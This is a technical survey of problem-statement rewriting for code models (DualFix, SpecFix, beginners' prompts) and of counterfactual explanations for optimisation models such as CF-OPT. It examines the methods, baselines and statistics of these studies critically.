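*From Failing to Passing* introduced DualFix in July 2026 as a way to solve programming problems that a code model has failed. The code model itself never changes. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the problem statement, and the procedure has three steps:

1. The rewriter receives the original statement and an error message, which gives the number of tests passed and the input and output of the first failing test. It rewords the statement to help the code model avoid this error, but it may not add constraints or examples.
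2. The code model writes a new program from the reworded statement, without seeing its failed program. If the new program passes every test, DualFix returns it.
3. Otherwise, the rewriter goes back to the original statement and applies a fixed list of rules, ignoring the error message. The code model then gets one last attempt.

An iterative version allows three rounds of error-based rewriting before it turns to the rules.

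Each rule has an IF part that names a pattern in the text, a THEN part that defines a small edit, and an EXCEPT part for cases where the edit would change the meaning. For example, if a statement gives its limits in symbols such as ≤, one rule rewrites them in plain English with the same numbers. Rules may restate, reorder or spell out what the statement already contains, but they may not add facts or hints, or change the sample inputs and outputs.

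A genetic search develops the rules in advance. Each candidate is a list of up to ten rules, and the search starts from six rules that the researchers wrote by hand. In each of ten generations, it picks parent lists that do best on at least one validation problem. It then makes new lists by having GPT-5-mini revise a list based on which problems that list fixed and broke, by deleting a rule at random, or by merging two lists. A revised or shortened list is kept only if it solves at least one more problem than its parent in a batch of 40. At the end, the final list is chosen based on results on 100 further problems.

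The batch of 40 is a lenient check. Of the 144 revised or shortened lists, 60 (42%) passed, and a change with no benefit could lead the model to solve one more problem by luck nearly that often. The final test, on 300 problems that the search never used, gives stronger evidence.

Four kinds of rule appeared in all four runs of the search: explaining technical terms, replacing symbols, completing yes-or-no conditions and making function names neutral. *From Failing to Passing* takes this as a sign that the rules capture general patterns, but they may have recurred partly because the search started from handwritten rules. When the search started from an empty list, it rediscovered the symbol-replacement rule, but its rules did not generalize to the test problems.

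### A problem that the rules solved

The paper's worked example comes from the contest site AtCoder. The problem gives a string of digits from 1 to 9 and asks for the sum of all the numbers that its unbroken stretches form. For "379" these are 3, 7, 9, 37, 79 and 379, so the answer is 514. Codestral-22B, a code model with 22 billion parameters, wrote a program that failed both available tests, and three rounds of error-based rewriting did not help. The rules then made these changes:

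| In the original | After the rewrite |
|---|---|
| The limits on N, in the typesetting code LaTeX | "N is at least 1 and at most 200000" |
| The task, as a double sum in formal notation | The same sum, after a sentence asking for the sum of f(i, j) over all valid pairs |
| Other raw LaTeX code | Ordinary mathematical symbols |

The new program passed both tests. Since the edits added no facts, the example suggests that notation alone can prevent a model from solving a problem it could otherwise solve.

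However, two tests are weak evidence that the program is correct. If both use short strings, a program that adds up the stretches one at a time would also pass. A string of 200,000 digits has about 20 billion stretches, so a correct program needs a shortcut. It can use the fact that the digit dᵢ in position i of N contributes dᵢ × i × 11…1, with N − i + 1 ones in the last factor. For "379" this gives 3 × 1 × 111 + 7 × 2 × 11 + 9 × 3 × 1 = 514.

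It is also unclear which change mattered, because all three happened at once. Six more runs would settle this, one for each change alone and one for each pair.

### How many failures DualFix fixed

*From Failing to Passing* tested three code models on 300 problems from each of two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (contest problems) and APPS (interview problems). The table shows how many of each model's failures each method fixed. In self-repair, the model receives its failed program and the error message, then returns a corrected program.

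| Benchmark and model | Failures | Self-repair | One error round | Rules only | DualFix | DualFix with three error rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 194 | 9 | 27 | 23 | 39 | 40 |
| LiveCodeBench, Codestral-22B | 190 | 15 | 20 | 41 | 49 | 57 |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72 | 20 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 33 |
| APPS, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 268 | 6 | 13 | 22 | 31 | 41 |
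| APPS, Codestral-22B | 253 | 15 | 24 | 35 | 44 | 54 |
| APPS, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 108 | 22 | 15 | 30 | 33 | 39 |

With Qwen and Codestral, DualFix fixed about three to five times as many failures as self-repair. DualFix had two attempts at each problem and self-repair had one, but with one attempt each on LiveCodeBench, the rules alone fixed 41 of Codestral's failures and self-repair fixed 15. Between 67% and 83% of these two models' failures were not fixed by any method.

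The rules that the search developed for Codestral also helped Claude Haiku 4.5, though Haiku's margin over self-repair was smaller, at 32 to 20 on LiveCodeBench. Haiku is the strongest of the three models but well behind the current best models, and the study does not show how much rewording would help them.

### Would any rewording have done as well?

The study needed a control group with a neutral paraphrase but did not include one. All three code models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next piece of text. The same prompt therefore always produces the same program, while any change to the prompt can produce a different one. If a model solves a problem in 30% of randomly sampled attempts but fails in its one greedy attempt, a neutral paraphrase might well succeed.

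The table gives weak evidence that this happened. DualFix fixes every problem that either error-based rewriting or the rules can fix, so for Codestral on LiveCodeBench, both methods fix the same 20 + 41 − 49 = 12 problems. The rules don't use the error message, yet they fixed 12 of the 20 problems that error-based rewriting fixed. For Haiku, they fixed 15 of 21. Something other than the information in the error message may have helped with these problems.

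*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, comes closest to the missing control. It made the wording of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems vaguer without trying to improve it, for instance by replacing "sort" with "arrange". With Codestral, this turned 45 failures into passes and 48 passes into failures. The vaguer wording thus fixed about 5.5% of Codestral's failures, compared with 21.6% for the rules alone in the DualFix study. For Qwen, the figures are about 6% and 11.9%.

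The rules therefore probably do more than random rewording, at least for Codestral. The comparison is rough because vague wording is not neutral and the two studies' conditions differed. Codestral solved 23% of the original problems in one study and 37% in the other. Random rewording may also fix a larger share for stronger models, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the share was about 10%.

Self-repair is also a weak baseline for small models. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes up to eight retries on simple Python problems. In one condition, the model received only the original prompt again and sampled a new program. In the others, it also saw its failed program and either just a notice that it had failed, the test results, or the test results with an instruction to diagnose the error first.

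The smallest model solved 74.9% of the problems when it simply tried again and 68.8% in each of the other three conditions. When the prompt included its failed program, a model often returned nearly the same one (33% to 68% of retries, against 2% to 14% without it). Test results appeared to help only in comparison with no retries, which would have left the smallest model at 56.6%.

DualFix never shows the code model its failed program, so some of its lead over self-repair may come from avoiding this problem. The 7-billion-parameter model in Verma's study is also one of the DualFix models. Plain retries fixed 42 of its 110 failures there, although the problems were easier and the model had eight attempts. At this size, retrying and self-repair worked about equally well. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* finds that for stronger models self-repair matches or beats resampling and uses less text,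 so self-repair may not be a weak baseline for Haiku.

A fairer test of rewriting allows the same number of attempts with the original prompt as with the rewritten one. In *StoryCoder*, Jang, Han and Yoo (2026) had a language model choose a type of algorithm for each problem and retell the problem as a story that keeps the constraints and examples. They compared ten programs based on these stories with ten based on the original statement. For three commercial models that wrote their own stories, the average share of LiveCodeBench problems with at least one correct program rose from 45.7% with the original statement to 50.7% with the stories.

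The average for eight open models rose from 26.4% to 32.2% with stories written by the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. With stories written by open models, it was only 26.1% to 29.4%, depending on which model wrote them and counting only problems with enough usable stories. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from Gemini's choice of algorithm. Jang and colleagues also generated code with little randomness, which tends to make ten programs from one prompt similar, so the stories had an advantage in variety.

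### From a repair to an explanation

DualFix does not look for the smallest edit. One could turn its result into a counterfactual explanation by comparing the successful statement with the original, undoing one change at a time, and running the code model again after each. A change stays undone only if the program still passes. When no remaining change can be undone without making the program fail, each one is necessary, given the others. With m separate changes, each round of checks takes at most m runs. The system would then show the user the remaining changes along with the code.

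Akli and colleagues came across a case in which a model wrote the correct program after they deleted one line from the prompt. The problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a network of roads. The correct method doubles the total length of the roads and subtracts the longest path through the network, which gives 18 − 7 = 11 in the sample. The model's original program subtracted only the longest single road and returned 18 − 4 = 14. The deleted line limited each road's length to 10⁹.

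They think the limit, together with a warning about large numbers in the sample, pushed the model toward the wrong algorithm. The experiment shows only that removing the line changed the output. Such an edit is useful for diagnosis, but it would teach users to leave out correct information.

Akli and colleagues also identify 69 problems where vaguer wording helped at least two of their ten models, and they take this as evidence that some original statements contain misleading cues. But if each model's improvements were spread at random over the 1,055 problems, vaguer wording would help at least two models on about 58 of them by chance. The number expected by chance is probably higher, because many problems are probably too hard for most of the models, which would concentrate the improvements on fewer problems.

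The closest existing system to a true counterfactual explanation for code models is SpecFix, from Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*. It takes its target from the examples in the problem statement:

1. The code model writes 20 programs from the statement. SpecFix runs them on generated inputs and groups those that behave alike.
2. If some groups agree with all the examples, the largest of them becomes the target and the other programs become the rejected ones. If no group does, SpecFix corrects a program from the largest group until it fits the examples, and uses the corrected version as the target.
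3. A language model sees the target and the rejected programs with their outputs, and makes the smallest change to the statement that would allow the first and exclude the others.
4. The code model writes 20 new programs. SpecFix keeps the change only if the programs agree with each other and with the examples better than before. It makes up to three attempts.

One prompt described a function to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs applied both operations to the vowels, as the example required. The other 90% swapped the case of consonants only. After SpecFix inserted "Additionally" between the two instructions, every program was correct. In another case, the prompt was to delete "repeating" connections, and all 20 programs wrongly kept one copy of each. Agreement between programs therefore does not show that a prompt is clear.

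Across three models and two benchmarks, SpecFix changed about 24% of the problem statements. The average success rate rose by a relative 34% on those statements and by 4.3 percentage points over all statements. Jia and colleagues also asked the same models to find and resolve ambiguities directly, without comparing programs. This lowered the overall success rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark, so rewriting alone does not explain SpecFix's improvement.

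SpecFix instructs the model to make a minimal edit but does not enforce this. Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o produced statements between 9% and 237% longer than the originals. To produce an explanation, the system would still need to remove every change that the result does not depend on.

### What students left out

In the beginners' prompts that Lucchetti and colleagues studied, however, wording seems to have mattered much less than missing facts. The 65 word substitutions they tried did little to help.

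To see how students reached their final prompts, the researchers drew a graph for each of 33 problems. Each node is a distinct pattern of test results, so differently worded prompts share a node if their programs give the same results. Each new prompt leads from the current node to another or back to the same one. Annotators marked whether each edit added a fact, removed one, gave more or less detail about one, or did none of these.

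The graph for the grocery bill problem has ten nodes, one of which is success. One student's first prompt had most of the facts but did not ask for rounding. The second made a trivial change. The third gave more detail about the structure of the list, which was already clear, and led back to a result the student had seen before. The fourth added a missing fact other than the need to round, and then the student gave up. Many other students reached success from that node by adding an instruction to round.

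Across 303 such sequences, students who never returned to an earlier result succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 30% for those who did. For cycles of more than three steps, the success rate was 14%. Facts were missing from the prompt in 90% of the cycles, but in 75% of them the students only reworded what the prompt already said. Of the 44 sequences that broke out of a cycle, 13 did so with a new fact, 20 with more detail about an existing one and 7 with a trivial edit. The cycles may not have caused the failures, since weaker students may be more likely both to get caught in a cycle and to fail.

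These graphs could be a source of explanations. A system could show a stuck student the edit that got other students past the same node, but nobody has tested this.

Wording did matter in a few cases. One prompt contained every necessary fact and an instruction to add an entry to a total "if the key is a planet". The function's input was also called "planets", and the model's code checked whether the key was in that input, which is always true. Renaming the input might have prevented the mistake, and DualFix has a rule that makes names neutral.

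### Complete statements and incomplete prompts

The two sets of evidence are compatible because they start from different prompts. A contest problem states every rule, its limits, the input format and several examples, so it usually has no missing fact to add, while a beginner's prompt often leaves out a fact the model needs. DualFix's rules are not allowed to add facts, so they could not have supplied the instruction to round.

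Akli and colleagues tested this more directly by removing one requirement at a time from the problem statements of two benchmarks. This lowered the success rate of ten models by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, where each problem consists of a function header and a short description, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench's longer statements repeat much of their information in the examples and format descriptions, so a model can often recover the missing requirement from them. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, instead added detail to short prompts. They identify explicit input and output formats, edge cases and step-by-step breakdowns as the most useful additions.

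The studies also count differently, so the same sensitivity to wording can look like dozens of repairs in one study and like no effect in another. *From Failing to Passing* starts from failures and counts how many become passes, so it doesn't count rewordings that would have broken a working prompt. Lucchetti and colleagues average the effect over good and bad prompts. When Akli and colleagues made the wording vaguer, Codestral's success rate fell by only 0.3 points, even though 93 problems switched between passing and failing.

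A search for explanations should therefore start with missing facts and try new wording only when the prompt is complete. The tests can supply these facts. In the grocery example, the expected results have two decimal places, which shows that the function has to round.

### Edits that change nothing and details that models miss

Sometimes an edited prompt yields exactly the program that had just failed. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment that produced the beginners' prompts, with 120 students and 48 problems. In 104 submissions, the student had changed the prompt but the model repeated its program. The paper gives this as 11% of the total, which matches the 960 pairs of student and problem. It would be about 4% of the roughly 2,500 submissions. It happened to 72 of the 120 students and accounts for 70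 of the 340 cases in which a student gave up on a problem.

The reverse happened about as often, with an unchanged prompt producing a genuinely different program in 86 of the 107 cases where students resubmitted one. Eight of these repeats led to success. If a student had made a trivial edit before one of them, such as changing a comma, they could easily have credited the edit for the success.

If a search edits some words in the prompt and the program stays the same, this shows only that editing those words alone was not enough to change the result.

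Explanations face a worse problem when a model overlooks an edit that should change the program. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Success is in the Details*, built a benchmark of 186 contest problems, each with a small change that calls for a different solution. In one example, the goal is to make the product of several numbers as large as possible, and "add one" becomes "double one". With 2, 3 and 4, adding one to the 2 works best and gives 36, but doubling any of the numbers gives 48. Experienced contest programmers checked the changed problems and wrote new solutions. The tests kept the same inputs, with new expected outputs.

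Most models did worse on the changed problems, often by more than 15%. The most common error was solving the original problem instead of the changed one. The drop was smaller for reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the changed problems. All of these models are now old. Special training did not close the gap. It raised a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from 59.9% to 60.8% on the changed problems and from 76.3% to 79.5% on the originals.

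If a model ignores a small change in wording that alters what the prompt asks for, the closest prompt that works will differ from the user's by more than a human reader would need. The explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but the user may learn from it to repeat or emphasise things that were already clear.

### How many runs does a claim of success need?

Code models usually choose their output partly at random, so a prompt has a success rate rather than a fixed result. Let p(s) be the probability that a program written from prompt s passes all the tests. The definition of a counterfactual explanation then becomes

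minimise d(s, s₀) over all s, subject to p(s) ≥ τ

where s₀ is the original prompt and τ is a required success rate, such as 0.9. The original prompt should also have a success rate well below τ, or there is nothing to explain.

A prompt that works in only 55% of runs would still succeed five times in a row 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate below 90% with the same confidence takes 29 successes in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

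As with spurious programs, the risk of a lucky pass grows when a search tries many prompts. If 100 rewordings each have a 20% success rate, about 20 will pass a single run, and a system that stops at the first success will present one of these as the explanation. A system can avoid this by using one run to pick promising rewordings and new runs to confirm them. DualFix would also benefit from a fresh set of tests, because the same tests end its search and measure its success.

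Showing that an edit made a difference takes even more runs. With n runs for each of two prompts whose success rates are near one half, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 1.96 × √(0.5/n), which is 25 percentage points for 30 runs and 10 points for 200. Detecting a 5-point effect takes almost 800 runs per prompt. Lucchetti and colleagues could study smaller effects with 200 programs per prompt because they combined the results of hundreds of prompts.

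*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies this kind of check to claims about what in a prompt influences a model. A claim counts as true if a specified change to the prompt makes a behaviour at least 30 percentage points more or less common. In one example, a model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses before the change and 1 of 30 after it. This 83-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a 20-point difference over 30 runs might be.

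Greedy decoding removes the need for repeated runs, but a prompt that succeeds can still fail when its wording changes slightly. When Akli and colleagues made the wording vaguer, about one in five of Codestral's passing programs failed, as did one in eight of Claude Sonnet 4's. A system that uses greedy decoding should therefore test several close variants of a rewording before recommending it.

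## Can gradients guide the search when the output is a route or a schedule?

The searches described so far try one wording after another because a sentence cannot change by a tiny amount. When the input is an image or a list of measurements, we can make tiny changes and use calculus to find which one helps most. *CF-OPT* (Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to explain models that return a whole route.

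These models have two parts. A neural network φ turns the input x into a list of costs, and a solver (an ordinary optimisation program) returns the cheapest solution that the rules allow:

y*(x) = arg min φ(x) · y, over all allowed solutions y

Their main example is a task from *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (Vlastelica, Paulus and colleagues, 2019) that uses terrain maps from the computer game Warcraft II. The network takes a map and predicts the cost of crossing each tile. The solver then finds the lowest-cost path from the top left corner to the bottom right. Here y has a 1 for every tile on the path and a 0 for every other tile, so φ(x) · y is the path's total cost. A user specifies a different path, and the explanation is a slightly changed map for which the model would output that path.

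The maps have 12 × 12 tiles. Even if paths could only go right or down, each map would have 705,432 of them, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the map. No method can collect training examples for each path the way label-flip methods do for each label.

The path itself also provides no useful gradient for a search. A small change in the costs usually leaves the lowest-cost path unchanged and occasionally changes it to a very different one. As Vlastelica and colleagues point out, the gradient exists almost everywhere, but it is zero. To train the network, they construct a substitute gradient by running the solver a second time, with higher costs for the parts of the path that increase the training error, and using the difference between the two paths. A search for explanations does not need this second run because it can use the costs instead of the path.

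### Three ways to state the target

*Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023) defined relative and absolute explanations. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues added a version with a margin, the ε-explanation.

| Type | Condition on the changed input |
|---|---|
| Relative | The wanted solution costs no more than the original one |
| Absolute | The wanted solution is the cheapest of all |
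| Margin | The original solution costs at least 1 + ε times as much as the cheapest |

An invented example shows how they differ. Routes A, B and C have costs 3 + x, 5 − x and 3.5, where x is the amount of traffic that has moved from B's road to A's. At first x is 0, so the solver picks A, but the user wants B.

| x | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Solver's choice | B minus A | B minus the cheapest |
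|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | A | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | A or C | 1 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 3.85 | 4.15 | 3.5 | C | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 | C | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | B or C | −1 | 0 |

The nearest relative explanation is x = 1, where B ties with A. It shows what made A better than B, but at x = 1 the solver would choose C. The nearest absolute explanation is x = 1.5, and only this type matches the goal constraint, since it makes B an optimal choice. B still ties with C there, so a system that must return B should move x slightly past 1.5. With a 10% margin, the nearest explanation is x = 0.85, where A costs 3.85 and C costs 3.5. The margin type doesn't require the user to specify a preferred route, so it suits people who only want to know how easily the present choice could become a bad one.

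Every absolute explanation is also a relative one, so the nearest absolute explanation is at least as far away as the nearest relative one. Either kind may not exist. Forel and colleagues predict costs by averaging over past days, with more weight on days that resemble the present one. If the wanted solution would have cost more than the chosen one on every past day, no change of circumstances can make its predicted cost lower than the chosen one's.

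They tested their method on a delivery route across central Los Angeles, using 1,000 past observations of travel times on 93 road segments. The model recommended a northern route, but the imagined delivery company had always taken a southern one. The seven features included the weather and the month, but changing only the time of day, from "Midday" to "AM", made the southern route the best of all. The relative explanation took 43 seconds to find and the absolute one took 63 seconds.

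This method uses an integer programming solver instead of gradients. The solver guarantees that the explanation is the nearest one and can handle categories such as "Midday". To reach an absolute explanation, the method first finds the nearest relative one and checks whether the wanted solution is now optimal. If not, it adds the requirement that the wanted solution must also be better than the new optimal one, and searches again. In the example, the first round gives x = 1, where C is optimal, and the second gives x = 1.5. To keep its guarantee, the method is restricted to two simple kinds of model, random forests and nearest-neighbour averages, so it can't explain a network that takes images as input.

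### The slope of the cost gap

CF-OPT turns each condition into a gap h(x) that has to fall to zero. With y₀ for the original solution and y′ for the wanted one, the gaps are

relative: h(x) = φ(x) · (y′ − y₀)

absolute: h(x) = φ(x) · (y′ − y*(x))

margin: h(x) = φ(x) · ((1 + ε) y*(x) − y₀)

In the example, the relative gap is 2 − 2x, so it shrinks by 2 for every unit of x. The absolute gap shrinks at the same rate up to x = 0.5, then at half that rate up to x = 1.5. Over the same range, the solver's output changes from A to C, but between jumps it doesn't show that B is getting closer. The gap has a slope because the lowest cost changes without jumping even where the cheapest route switches, because both routes cost the same at the switch. The gap can therefore guide the search as a label's probability does for a classifier.

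The margin version can start the search in the wrong direction. While A is the lowest-cost route, its gap is 1.1 × A − A, or 0.1 × (3 + x), which grows with x, so a search that follows the slope from x = 0 moves away from the answer at 0.85. The slope points the right way only beyond x = 0.5, where C costs less than A and the gap is 0.85 − x. This problem is general, because the original solution always has the lowest cost at the start, and the slope there shows only how to lower that cost further. CF-OPT still finds margin explanations, presumably because a change to a map alters the costs of many paths at once. It would be safer to start from a slightly altered input on which another path already has the lowest cost.

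### Balancing distance against the goal

A search that only closed the gap could wander far from the original input, so CF-OPT minimises a combined score, called an augmented Lagrangian:

E(x, λ) = d(x, x₀) + λ h(x) + (ρ/2) h(x)²

The first term is the distance from the original input. The last term penalises any remaining gap, with a fixed weight ρ. At each step, the search changes x slightly to lower E and raises the multiplier λ in proportion to the gap.

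Without λ, the search would stop too early. With a relative gap of 2 − 2x, a squared distance of x² and ρ = 1, the sum x² + (2 − 2x)²/2 is smallest at x = 2/3, where B still costs 4.33 and A costs 3.67. Because the gap there is positive, λ keeps growing and pushes x higher until the gap closes at x = 1. With a step size of 0.1, x goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.70 and 0.76, then slowly approaches 1.

The algorithm checks the actual condition after every step, keeps the best input that has passed, and stops when further steps no longer noticeably improve it. Computing the slope for a relative explanation takes no solver call, because both solutions are known. The other two types need one call per step. Any explanation CF-OPT returns has passed the check, as with the search through a grammar. But it is only guaranteed to be a local minimum, so a closer explanation may exist.

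### Changes that nobody can see

A Warcraft map of 96 × 96 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 27,648 numbers. When Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues let the search change these numbers directly, it found a map that looked just like the original but for which the model chose the desired path. They had to magnify the difference ten times to make it visible.

Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They contain tiny changes that alter a model's output but nothing a person would consider relevant. This map is an excellent counterfactual by the formal definition, since it is very close to the original and reaches the target. It also shows a developer a real and worrying flaw in the network, but it doesn't help a person understand why the path avoids the mountain.

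CF-OPT deals with this by restricting the search to realistic maps. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on the same maps as the model. The encoder compresses a map into a code of 64 numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into a map. The search changes the code instead of the pixels, and the network φ receives only decoded maps. Because the decoder has learned to generate forests, rocks and water, it can't easily produce an invisible pattern of noise.

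Some codes still decode into unrealistic maps, so the score includes a plausibility term, β(|z| − 7.97)², where |z| is the length of the code z. Training pushes the codes toward a normal distribution in 64 dimensions. The squared length of such a vector is a sum of 64 terms that average 1, so the length is nearly always close to √64 = 8 (the exact average is 7.97). For the training maps, 84.8% of codes are within 1 of this length. Hardly any map has a code near all zeros, even though that is the most probable point.

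The autoencoder's copy of an image can look right but still make the network predict different costs, which can change the shortest path before the search begins. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues therefore train the autoencoder to preserve the predicted costs as well as the picture, by adding the penalty α|φ(x) − φ(x̃)|², where x̃ is the copy of x.

### What the Warcraft experiments found

Many of the published explanations are easy to read. On one map, the shortest path runs along a mountain down to the bottom edge, and the wanted path crosses the mountain diagonally. The relative explanation extends the mountain to the bottom edge and changes nothing else. This makes the original path worse rather than the wanted one better, which is enough for a relative explanation. Another explanation removes a forest at the left edge. In a series of margin explanations, small changes to a few blocks of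 forest in the centre made the original path 30%, 50% and 70% worse than the best one, so an error in the map would matter most in those blocks.

On 1,000 test maps, cost-aware training with a larger weight α kept the original shortest path much closer to optimal on the decoded copy. Up to α = 2, the copies also looked more like the originals. In 50 searches for absolute explanations, weights of at least 0.5 clearly improved the combined score for distance and plausibility.

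To measure plausibility, the researchers passed each explanation through an autoencoder. Invisible noise tends to vanish in the copy, so if an explanation relies on such noise, the wanted path stops being the shortest. By this test, the explanations from CF-OPT were much more stable than those from the direct search over pixels (40 of each), and a larger weight β on the plausibility term made them more stable still. The test somewhat favours CF-OPT because its maps already come out of an autoencoder, and another of the same design will copy them easily. People did not rate the maps or try to learn from them.

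The researchers also tried a term that pulls codes toward zero, β|z|², and found that the explanations scored far worse as β increased. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the score includes the term itself. A typical code has a squared length of about 64, so it adds 64β to the score under this version and almost nothing under the other, even if both versions lead to the same map.

Further tests used tables of numbers instead of images. Relative and margin explanations took about the same number of steps on grids from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10. Absolute explanations took far more steps on larger grids, because the wanted path has to beat every other path and the number of paths grows very quickly. In a second task, choosing items under weight limits, many absolute explanations did not exist when the input had only a few features, because a simple model with few inputs can produce only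 a narrow range of values. In those cases the search ran to its limit of 6,000 steps without finding one.

### Changing the rules instead of the costs

In all of these tasks the input affects only the costs, but questions about schedules often concern the constraints, such as how much a machine can handle or how much customers need. Several recent studies look for counterfactual explanations of optimisation problems with no neural network, treating the problem itself as the input.

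Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, explain how a grid operator divides production among power stations. In a small network with five stations, the cheapest one produced 233.8 of its possible 500 megawatts, and they asked why it did not produce at least 400. The smallest change in demand that would have led to this was an increase from 140 to 190 megawatts at one location. Oddly, the extra demand relieves one of the four lines that were at full capacity, though not the one with the highest shadow price, which is the amount that the total cost would fall if a line could carry one more megawatt. A shadow price is also a slope, but of the total cost, and it does not show which change would bring about a particular plan.

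The researchers also explain schedules that say which stations run in which hours. A user asks why a station stayed off at a certain time, and the explanation gives the smallest change in demand that would have switched it on. Because every decision is on or off, exact methods soon become too slow, and the researchers could explain larger cases only by drawing on similar problems they had already solved.

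A change in the rules can remove the gradient that CF-OPT relies on. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten, 2026) shows this with a small problem. A planner must pick exactly two of three items, at the lowest total cost, that together earn at least 10 points. The items cost 3, 1 and 2, and earn a₁, a₂ and 3 points. If a₁ is 8 and a₂ is 3, the planner picks items 1 and 2, which cost 4 and earn 11 points, over items 1 and 3, which cost 5. The user wants a pair that includes item 3, and only the points may change.

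If a₂ drops below 2, items 1 and 2 no longer earn enough, and items 1 and 3 are chosen instead. Until then the cost gap stays at exactly 1, so a search gets no signal that it is approaching the answer. There is no nearest answer, because 1.9 and 1.99 work but 2 does not. A second group of answers begins at a₂ = 7, where items 2 and 3 become allowed and are chosen at a cost of 3. No value between the two groups works, so a search that starts in the wrong direction would change a₂ by 4 when a change of just over 1 would be enough.

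Goerigk and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best counterfactual lies on the borders at which a solution becomes allowed or forbidden. They build a decision tree that divides the possible parameter values along these borders. On two standard types of problem, the tree gave good explanations much faster than existing methods, but without a guarantee that they were the nearest.

Exact answers are impractical to compute for most real problems. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025) prove that the question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if only one rule may change. Under standard assumptions, it would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any ordinary integer problem instantly, because checking a single candidate already requires solving such a problem. Their exact methods need up to a few hours for 40 items.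 They also distinguish weak explanations, where at least one of the best solutions is wanted, from strong explanations, where all of them are. In the route example, the tie at x = 1.5 is a weak explanation, and any x above 1.5 is a strong one.

The task is easier if the wanted solution doesn't have to be the best one in the changed problem. It only has to be allowed there and roughly as good as the original solution was in the original problem. *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization* (2025) identifies a convex structure in explanations of this type, which rules out separate regions of answers like those in the example with the items. These explanations are also called "relative", but they compare different things from the relative explanations of Forel and colleagues.

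*Relative Explanations for Contextual Problems with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger, 2025) applies this type of explanation to a company that opens two shops and competes with others for customers. The best choice is sites 1 and 2, and the user asks what would have to change for the company to open site 3. The smallest change makes site 1 more attractive, by 0.35 on the model's scale. Site 1 then draws enough extra customers for the company to replace site 2 with site 3 without losing customers overall. This is correct but hardly what the user wanted to know. When the researchers also penalised large shifts in where customers shop, the answer was to make site 3 itself more attractive, by 0.693. That change is about twice as large but much more useful. The penalty also cut the average computing time for one set of larger problems from 266 seconds to 6. As with the Warcraft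 maps, the nearest explanation was sensible only after the researchers added a second measure of closeness.

Searches for counterfactual routes and schedules can also produce impossible inputs. *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (Afifi, 2026) studies neural networks that build a delivery route or a factory schedule one decision at a time, much as a neural parser builds a program. For each decision, the method tries 128 random changes to the problem, keeps the smallest one that leads to a different decision, and has a solver confirm that the changed problem makes sense. Without these checks, about 81% of the random changes to delivery problems were nonsense, such as a negative demand or a delivery window that closed before it opened. With them, the method found an explanation for 344 of 384 delivery decisions but only 59 of 384 scheduling decisions. Any different decision counted as a success,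 so a search for one particular schedule would succeed less often.

### What carries over to programs

CF-OPT needs an objective that is a sum over the parts of the solution. Some parsers meet this condition because they score every possible part of a parse tree separately and pick the tree with the best total. The tree then takes the place of the route, and the difference between two trees' scores has a gradient. In a parser such as TranX, the score of each piece depends on the pieces before it. The difference between two given programs' scores is still easy to calculate, but no solver can find the best program by adding up fixed scores. If the target is a denotation, there is no sum at all, and the search again has only a yes-or-no test.

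The input is the greater obstacle. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues list the need for continuous inputs as a limitation of their method, and Ramírez-Ayerbe and Frejinger say the same of theirs. A neural parser turns each word into a vector, so a search could follow the gradient from the vector for "circle" toward the one for "ball". If the parser's output changes 40% of the way along, the search stops at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. The nearest word is still "circle", with which the command fails. If the search continues until it reaches a real word, that word may affect the parser but make no sense to a reader, which would be the textual equivalent of the invisible noise on the maps.

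An autoencoder for sentences would keep the wording natural, but as its latent code changes gradually, the decoded sentence stays the same for a while and then switches to another one. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere again, this time on the input side.

Research on writing programs from examples suggests a way around this. *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024) represents programs as points in a continuous space and uses gradients to look for one that fits the examples. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) lets every position in a program hold a mixture of symbols. The search starts from several points with very even mixtures and gradually sharpens the mixtures until one symbol dominates in each position. Both methods change the program rather than the request, so they don't produce explanations.

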